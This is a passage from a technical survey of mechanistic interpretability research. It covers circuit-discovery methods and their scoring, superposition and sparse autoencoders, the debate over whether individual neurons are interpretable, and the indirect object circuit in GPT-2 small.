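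More flexible maps might find it, but they have the same problem as probes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained maps on language models with random weights, which can't identify indirect objects, and reached 100% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that can, because the map had learned the task itself.

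This issue arose in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark, when one team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Average accuracy for the variable holding a city's country in Llama-3.1 rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues want further checks that the variable is present in the model rather than created by the nonlinear map. An obvious check would be a control with random weights, like that of Sutter and colleagues.

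### Finding and scoring circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand through a long series of patching experiments. Automated methods treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reads the earlier one's output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, too many to test every combination of them.

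ACDC, a method from 2023, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and drops the edge for good if the output probabilities change by less than a threshold. This is slow. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, needed about 736 GPU-hours for a study built on 75 such circuits. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

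$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the signal on the edge and $m$ the logit difference. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does for inputs. Other methods learn a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping too many edges.

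To score a circuit $C$, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and calculate its faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone gives the same logit difference as the full network. The full network itself scores 1 by definition, so the circuit's size matters too, usually measured as the share of edges it keeps. A circuit should also be complete, which means it includes everything the network uses for the task. A rough test is to remove the circuit and see whether the rest of the network can still do the task. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model and checking that performance falls equally in both.

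The benchmark compares methods at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, on tasks involving names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It summarises the curve of faithfulness against circuit size with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better, and faithfulness above 1 is penalised as much as faithfulness equally far below it. The table gives some of the CMD scores from 2025.

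| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP on whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG had the best average. It only approximates exact patching, but exact patching did much worse on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it takes so much compute. They also point out that it measures each edge separately and can miss the effect of removing many edges at once.

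Scores have risen quickly since then. In the 2025 competition, a combination of four methods reached a CPR of 2.43 for names in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two. By September 2026, a method that learns one ranking of edges for all circuit sizes had taken the lead on the leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 for this method, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

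A circuit with a faithfulness of 5 copies the model poorly, though. It favours the right answer far more strongly than the model does, presumably because it leaves out components that suppress that answer. Arora and colleagues themselves list this as a flaw of CPR. They add that large circuits dominate the score, and that even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from the half of the range where nearly everything is included. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the released circuits on twelve combinations of model and task and found an average CMD of about 0.92, against 0.24 for their own method. So the leading method is very good at finding components that promote an answer, which is what CPR was meant to reward, but much worse at reproducing the model's behaviour.

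Faithfulness is also weak evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed each circuit and measured the damage to the intended task and to others. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads chosen by one version of EAP-IG disrupted the intended task about as much as the best methods did on four of five tasks. On three of the five, it did more damage, on average, to the other tasks than to the intended one. The method repeatedly ranked the same heads at the top, which suggests that they are general-purpose. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, reports its measures separately because they can disagree.

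### When the score prefers the worse circuit

The choice of ablation also affects these scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some components of published circuits for others to make many circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how close its output probabilities were to the model's, then measured its performance on new prompts, for most tasks by how often it gave the model's answer. On a task about comparing years, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts in 4.4% of pairs with resampled ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. In the zero-ablation pairs where this happened, the better-scoring circuit did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

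Zero ablation can be more reliable than mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared the published circuit for the names task with altered versions, faithfulness scores were higher for the worse circuit in 33.9% of pairs with mean ablation and 3.9% with zero ablation. For circuits from four automated methods, even resampling gave the worse circuit a higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

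The check on new prompts also uses resampled ablation, which probably makes resampling look better than an independent standard would. Still, the experiment shows that a circuit's rank can depend heavily on what replaces the rest of the network. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the altered inputs that the remaining components receive. As evidence, they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected cases of wrong preference, and the preference reversed in 96.

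### Several circuits for one task

Two papers from 2026, which share an author, examine whether a task has only one circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the names task, and penalised each new search for reusing edges from an earlier one. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the network, and both ranked the right name higher in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. On eight other tasks and subtasks, the searches found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5% to 11% and were at least 91% accurate. Across 20 searches on the names task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

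Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many distinct mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, about what guessing between two names would achieve. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are disproportionately important, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

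Most of these experiments used zero ablation and a lenient test that checked only which of two names scored higher. One circuit passed this test 86.7% of the time with just three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP layer to a single attention head and on to the output. The circuit lacks the edges that determine where this head attends, so the head's attention can't depend on the text. Wang and colleagues had found that in the intact model the same head lowers the score of the name it attends to. If the head spreads its attention over the whole sentence, it will lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", and so favour the right answer without identifying who gave what to whom. The circuit would then be passing the test by using a real property of the head in a way the model normally doesn't.

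A stricter objective made the circuits more alike, but still far from identical. When Chen and colleagues used a mask-learning method that rewarded only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits for the names task overlapped by 6%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the minimum was 34%. ACDC, which is also designed to match the full output, gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it visited the heads in each layer.

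Makou and colleagues compared circuits without trying to make them differ. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a copying task in which A B C D … A B C should continue with D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four. Three runs of ACDC for each condition and model produced 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their edges, depending on the model, and circuits for the same band shared only slightly more. Someone looking only at structure might have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

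The researchers then tested the circuits on each other's inputs. Adding the edges found in only one condition to the core shared by all five improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as it did on the condition the edges came from. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest. In the same four models, swapping activations between bands gave the predicted word at least 94% of the time. But in the largest model, circuits for common words reached only 72% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words reached 92% on common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

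They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. Small transformers learned to copy a word after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another, and direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models was consistent with the copying result. These results make a strong case that different circuits can reflect the same computation, at least at the level of whole components, but the tests could not detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

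Many earlier studies would have missed the variation because they kept all the outputs of any component in the circuit, including edges the search had rejected. Scoring the shared core this way overstated its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only its own edges.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues show that very different sets of edges can produce the right answer, but not that those sets use different methods. Makou and colleagues show that different sets of edges can carry out the same method, though they tested tasks and inputs where there was little reason to expect more than one method. Both groups advise against treating a single discovered circuit as *the* mechanism, and Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find. It is still unknown whether an intact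 model uses several independent routes at once. To find out, researchers would have to ablate the proposed routes separately and together in the same model.

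## How networks encode what they read or see

Most of the circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers. To explain what passes between those components, researchers also have to know how activations encode a property such as "this city is in Texas". The usual hypothesis is that each property has its own direction in activation space. If $v_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $f_k$ its strength, the activation vector is roughly a weighted sum:

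$$x \approx f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + \dots + f_n v_n$$

On this view, a stronger feature adds a longer vector in the same direction, and "Texas" adds the same vector regardless of which other features are active. This encoding suits the architecture because attention heads and neurons first take dot products with the residual stream, so they can read a feature's strength in one step.

Evidence that networks encode concepts as directions in vector space predates transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues took the vector that a language network had learned for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Excluding those three words, the word nearest to the result was "queen". Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's activations, provides similar evidence, because the same vector often has a similar effect on very different prompts.

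### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons represent a single feature, which is the simplest arrangement. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are an example. Another neuron in the same network responds to both cats and cars. Researchers call a neuron with several seemingly unrelated meanings polysemantic.

Few neurons in language models seemed interpretable. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

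The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network fits in more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap.

### Five features in a plane

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to encode five features, A to E. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, so the five features can't each have a direction perpendicular to all the others. The network can instead space five directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and read each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation vector. The table shows the readings when each active feature has a strength of 1.

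| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, it leaks cos 72° = 0.31 into each neighbour and cos 144° = −0.81 into the other two. The next layer can remove the leak by ignoring every reading of 0.31 or less. This also works when A and B are active together, but it fails for A and C because their leaks add up at B, which becomes the only reading above the threshold even though B is inactive.

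How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If five features are each independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active in only about 2% of the cases where at least one is. If each is active half the time, that share rises to about 84%.

The arrangement also produces polysemantic neurons. If the first neuron's axis lies along A, the neuron has an activation of 1 for A and 0.31 for each of B and E, even if the three are unrelated.

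Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that gradient descent can find this solution. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

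In a 1,000-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude, so a network can fit far more than 1,000 directions that hardly overlap. The interference from these small overlaps still adds up, typically to around 0.3 with 100 features active at once. Superposition therefore requires sparse features, meaning that only a few are active at a time. The toy experiment shows that networks can learn such a code, but not how much of a large model works this way.

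### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does use superposition, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the main tool for this. It is a second network that computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the model and $f$ a much longer list of feature strengths. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

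$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the SAE has to rebuild each vector from a few features. Researchers fix the length of the columns because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column. The penalty also makes the strengths too low, so many later SAEs omit it and keep only the $k$ strongest features.

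The loss has no term for how the model later uses $x$. Transcoders, a related kind of network, instead learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to bugs in code or to descriptions of deception.

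Even this SAE was incomplete. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million features were never active on the text they checked.

The size of an SAE also affects which features it contains. In Anthropic's earlier work on a one-layer model, a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had three. So researchers can't tell how many features a model has by counting those in an SAE, because they chose the SAE's size themselves.

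### Reasons to doubt SAE features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights. The results were similar to those for trained models on standard measures of reconstruction and of how well short descriptions predict a feature's activity. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such findings to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis, uncorrected for the number of places tested, detected responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

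The likely reason is that text is sparse. Each passage contains only a few of the words in a language, and even a random network gives different words different vectors, which an SAE can separate. A feature for a single word is therefore poor evidence of anything the model learned. But nothing in a random network would make it represent an English name, its Japanese translation and a photograph with the same direction, so this objection applies much less to the Golden Gate feature.

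SAEs have also done badly against simpler methods:

- In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested steering and concept detection on Gemma-2 models, plain prompting was the best way to steer. For detection, the average difference between activations with and without a concept did better than SAE features.
- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 classification tasks, including tasks with few examples or wrong labels, where SAEs might be expected to help. Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement.
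- Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that were missing from its training data. Probes restricted to a few SAE features did clearly worse on those. Training the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The DeepMind team then made SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

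All these tests used concepts the researchers had chosen beforehand, which favours probes trained on labelled examples. SAEs may be more useful for noticing things nobody thought to label, and the DeepMind team found them fairly helpful for spotting misleading correlations in datasets. Still, no single SAE feature was enough to detect harmful intent, as one should have been if the SAE had isolated the model's own feature for it.

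An SAE can also break up a concept in misleading ways. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature that seemed to respond to words starting with S but stayed inactive on some of them, such as "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, so the SAE used one feature rather than two. SAEs also leave out a lot of what is in the activations. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at one layer with their SAE reconstruction usually makes a model's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

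### Curved representations

A single direction works well for encoding how strongly a property is present, but less well for a quantity with many exact values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) examined one such quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of characters in the current line. To predict the next line break in a text whose lines are all about the same width, the model has to track this count, even though it reads tokens of varying length.

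The researchers averaged the model's activations at each character count. The averages lay on a curve that winds through about six dimensions, not on the straight line that a single direction would have produced. A sparse autoencoder represented the curve with around ten overlapping features, each active over a range of counts.

A plausible reason for the winding curve is that it keeps neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors or many dimensions. If the counts lay on a straight line, the model could tell 41 from 42 reliably only if each step were large, which would make the vector for 150 very long. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would separate them well but take up 150 dimensions.

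It also makes comparisons easy. Take a simplified version with one circle, where the count $c$ has the position $p(c) = (\cos \omega c, \sin \omega c)$ and the line width $k$ has the position $p(k)$. An attention head can rotate one of the two before taking their dot product. If it turns $p(k)$ back by $r$ characters, it gets

$$p(c) \cdot p(k - r) = \cos\big(\omega (k - c - r)\big)$$

This is largest when $r$ characters remain on the line ($k - c = r$). Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work much like this, with different heads specialising in different distances from the end of the line.

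Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in 2024 that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. They also found that changing the position on a circle can change the model's answer to a question such as "What day is two days after Monday?"

These findings are consistent with superposition, because several curves can share a space just as several directions can. But they make an SAE harder to interpret. Someone looking through its dictionary would find ten separate features for line position and could easily miss that they all describe one variable.

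### The reinterpretation of InceptionV1

SAEs and similar methods assume that neurons mix too many unrelated things to be studied directly. *Zoom In* presented evidence for that view, but Cammarata, one of its authors, now argues that the team misread it. Superposition, if it explains polysemantic neurons, would mean that unrelated things share a neuron merely because they rarely interfere with each other, so the grouping would carry almost no information. But if neurons group related things, researchers can study them without training a second network.

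Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the essay. *Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car feature fed into a set of dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the car in that combination so that later neurons could read it out again. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no second published circuit with the right form.

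Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and faults in the architecture that made the late layers overflow. Later architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a neuron for cars in general where large ones had neurons for particular cars. This is the essay's strongest argument, because superposition predicts that a smaller network will instead mix more unrelated things.

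Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final neuron would think its meanings were unrelated. However, an ingenious reader can find some link between almost any two things, which weakens this kind of explanation. The V shape in both cats and cars is close to being such a link. Watching the neuron change during training, as Cammarata did in some cases, is better evidence than finding a link afterwards.

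Modern vision models still have neurons that don't seem to represent a single concept. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) show one in the last layer of the vision transformer DINOv2 that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. To separate the three, they recorded how much each unit in the previous layer contributed whenever the neuron was strongly active, and grouped these cases by their pattern of contributions. They then replaced the neuron with one subunit for each group, dividing its incoming weights so that the subunits add up exactly to the original. Unlike a sparse autoencoder (SAE), this method loses no information. But because this neuron was picked for illustration, it is weak evidence of how common such neurons are.

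### Neurons in language models

Cammarata's best-known figure concerns Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this kind of model multiplies two numbers:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate}}) \, (x \cdot w_{\text{up}})$$

SiLU is close to zero for most negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so the first factor works like a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Cammarata counts these poles separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and Cammarata and colleagues did not yet understand roughly 2–4%.

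The estimate depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the number a rough guide rather than a precise measurement. Counting poles separately also raises the estimate, since a neuron with a different job at each end counts as two clean poles. The result is still much higher than the 1.7% from 2023, but the models, the tools and the standard of judgement all changed in between.

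The essay drew enthusiastic reactions online, but also objections, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, said it gave the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

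These objections date from October, before Goodfire published its measurements. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends every token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the others to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

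They then examined what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. Some really were polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "tornado".

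AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways. Given a description, a model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the neuron's activations were strong, using the description to predict them token by token repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The model could also use a description to write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens did.

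Comparison with random text is the easiest of these tests for a description to pass. The description "American places" would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text but would be wrong about what the neuron detects. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026), which takes no side in the dispute, uses a harder comparison. To find neurons for Python's "for" loop, it takes each neuron's response to "for" in a loop and subtracts its response to the same word in a comment, a string or another grammatical role.

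These results are much stronger evidence than a hunch, but they don't confirm or refute the 90% figure, because they concern a different model and mostly its strongest activations.

### How many neurons each prediction needs

The 2.9% result came from a single model. A follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), extended it to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the share of neurons kept fell as the models grew, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number kept still rose, because larger models have so many more neurons.

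| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The follow-up also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% understates the share of neurons kept. The model has one more expert, which processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the neurons in use. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

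The title of the follow-up claims more than this. The number of neurons a prediction needs doesn't determine how many functions each neuron has, and a model could need 286,000 neurons that are all easy to describe. The numbers do show that a complete account of a single prediction would be very long, and would get longer as models grow.

### Reading neurons by what they add

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached the question through neurons' effects on the output. A neuron can only add or subtract one fixed vector, whatever activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron raises the score of "John".

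They also found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This makes neurons easier to interpret, because the context usually makes clear which meaning applies. But it is weak evidence against superposition, which also predicts a low figure because it works only if the features that share a neuron rarely occur together.

Even if each neuron represented a single feature, the residual stream would still have superposition. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which all add their vectors to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That many vectors can't all be perpendicular, so some must overlap, and components that read the residual stream would have to work despite the resulting interference.

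### Groups of neurons

Single neurons may also be too small a unit of analysis. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's effect on the prediction by multiplying its activation by a gradient. They then linked neurons that were important on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, and split the resulting network into communities of at most 128 neurons.

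One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers tested it on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", using KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six, plus four that are important on a large share of all prompts, and removing the other 86,006 neurons in the same layers gave a median of 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed them all.

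Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities, for tasks such as closing brackets, copying a name from earlier in the text, and adding numbers. But the communities cover a small part of what the model does. On new prompts, they explained the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, at least four layers in 8.7%, and at least twelve in 3.3%. The rest may depend on larger groups, or on groups the method missed.

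Coverage this low weakens the broad claim that networks are already clean, since we can describe a neuron without knowing how it combines with others. It matters less for using neurons in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap gave neurons the kind of test that SAEs had failed. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and using them didn't require training a second network.

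## How attention carries information through a text

A neuron can't connect a name to something that came earlier in the text, so this depends on attention heads.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head at position $i$ turns the vector there into a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$. It also turns the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ into a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$. The dot products of the query with the keys determine the attention weights:

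$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in a query or key, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. If three positions have exponents of 5, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, so nearly all the attention goes to the first position.

The value at each position, $v_j = x_j W_V$, determines what the head copies from there. In the example, the head adds almost exactly $v_1 W_O$ to the residual stream.

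It is often harder to explain where a head attends than what it copies, because its queries and keys both depend on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Anthropic did not publish a method for explaining attention patterns in terms of features until July 2025, and attribution graphs made without that method do not explain these patterns.

### Induction heads

Induction heads continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A B and later A again, they raise the score of B. For example, suppose a story introduces "Marta Quill" and later mentions "Marta" again, and each name is a single token. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Quill":

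1. At "Quill", a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and copies "Marta" into the residual stream. The vector at "Quill" now encodes both "this is Quill" and "the previous token was Marta", in different directions.
2. At the second "Marta", the induction head's query encodes the current token, "Marta". Its keys encode the previous token at each position. The best match is the key at "Quill".
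3. The induction head attends to "Quill" and copies it, which raises the logit of "Quill" as the next token.

The induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head because it reads that head's output. Without that output, a head matching on "Marta" could attend only to the earlier "Marta", not to the word after it.

This procedure doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it should also work on nonsense. Wang and colleagues therefore tested for induction heads in GPT-2 small using repeated sequences of random tokens. They checked whether a head attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's logit. The model could not have memorised these sequences, so a head that does both must be using the prompt. Induction heads form fairly abruptly during training, and researchers have proposed them as the main mechanism of in-context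 learning.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues ran this test while studying the circuit for the names task, which for several years was the standard example of a mechanism in a language model. The right next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

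"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Working backwards from the output, the researchers identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven types. One type, the S-inhibition heads, makes later heads attend less to the subject (the "S"), which here is "John".

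| Type of head | Number | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as following "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | indicates where "John" appeared before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | indicates where "John" appeared before |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
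| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | replaces the name movers if they are ablated |

In effect, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. To test whether name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors of many names by each head's value and output matrices and converted the results into token scores. For name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

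The induction heads and duplicate-token heads supply a position, which the S-inhibition heads pass on to the name movers. This is an unusual role for the induction heads, which here don't help to predict "went", the word that followed "John" the first time. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from a sentence with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore mostly pass on the position of "John" rather than the name.

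With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's, which is the faithfulness score usually quoted for the circuit. But the circuit failed the strictest test of completeness, because removing some sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model gave logit differences up to 3.09 apart. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, so it scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit despite leaving out heads that matter. The study also left the MLP layers intact and did not explain them, although GPT-2 small can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are ablated.

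### What later studies changed

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much the 87% depended on the method. They varied whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, whether to use mean or resampled ablation, and whether to keep a head at every token or only at the positions where the circuit uses it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The median was well over 100% when they kept only the specified connections at the specified positions, which is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues proposed. Scores also differed greatly between prompts, so the 87% average is a poor guide to how well the circuit matches the model on any one sentence.

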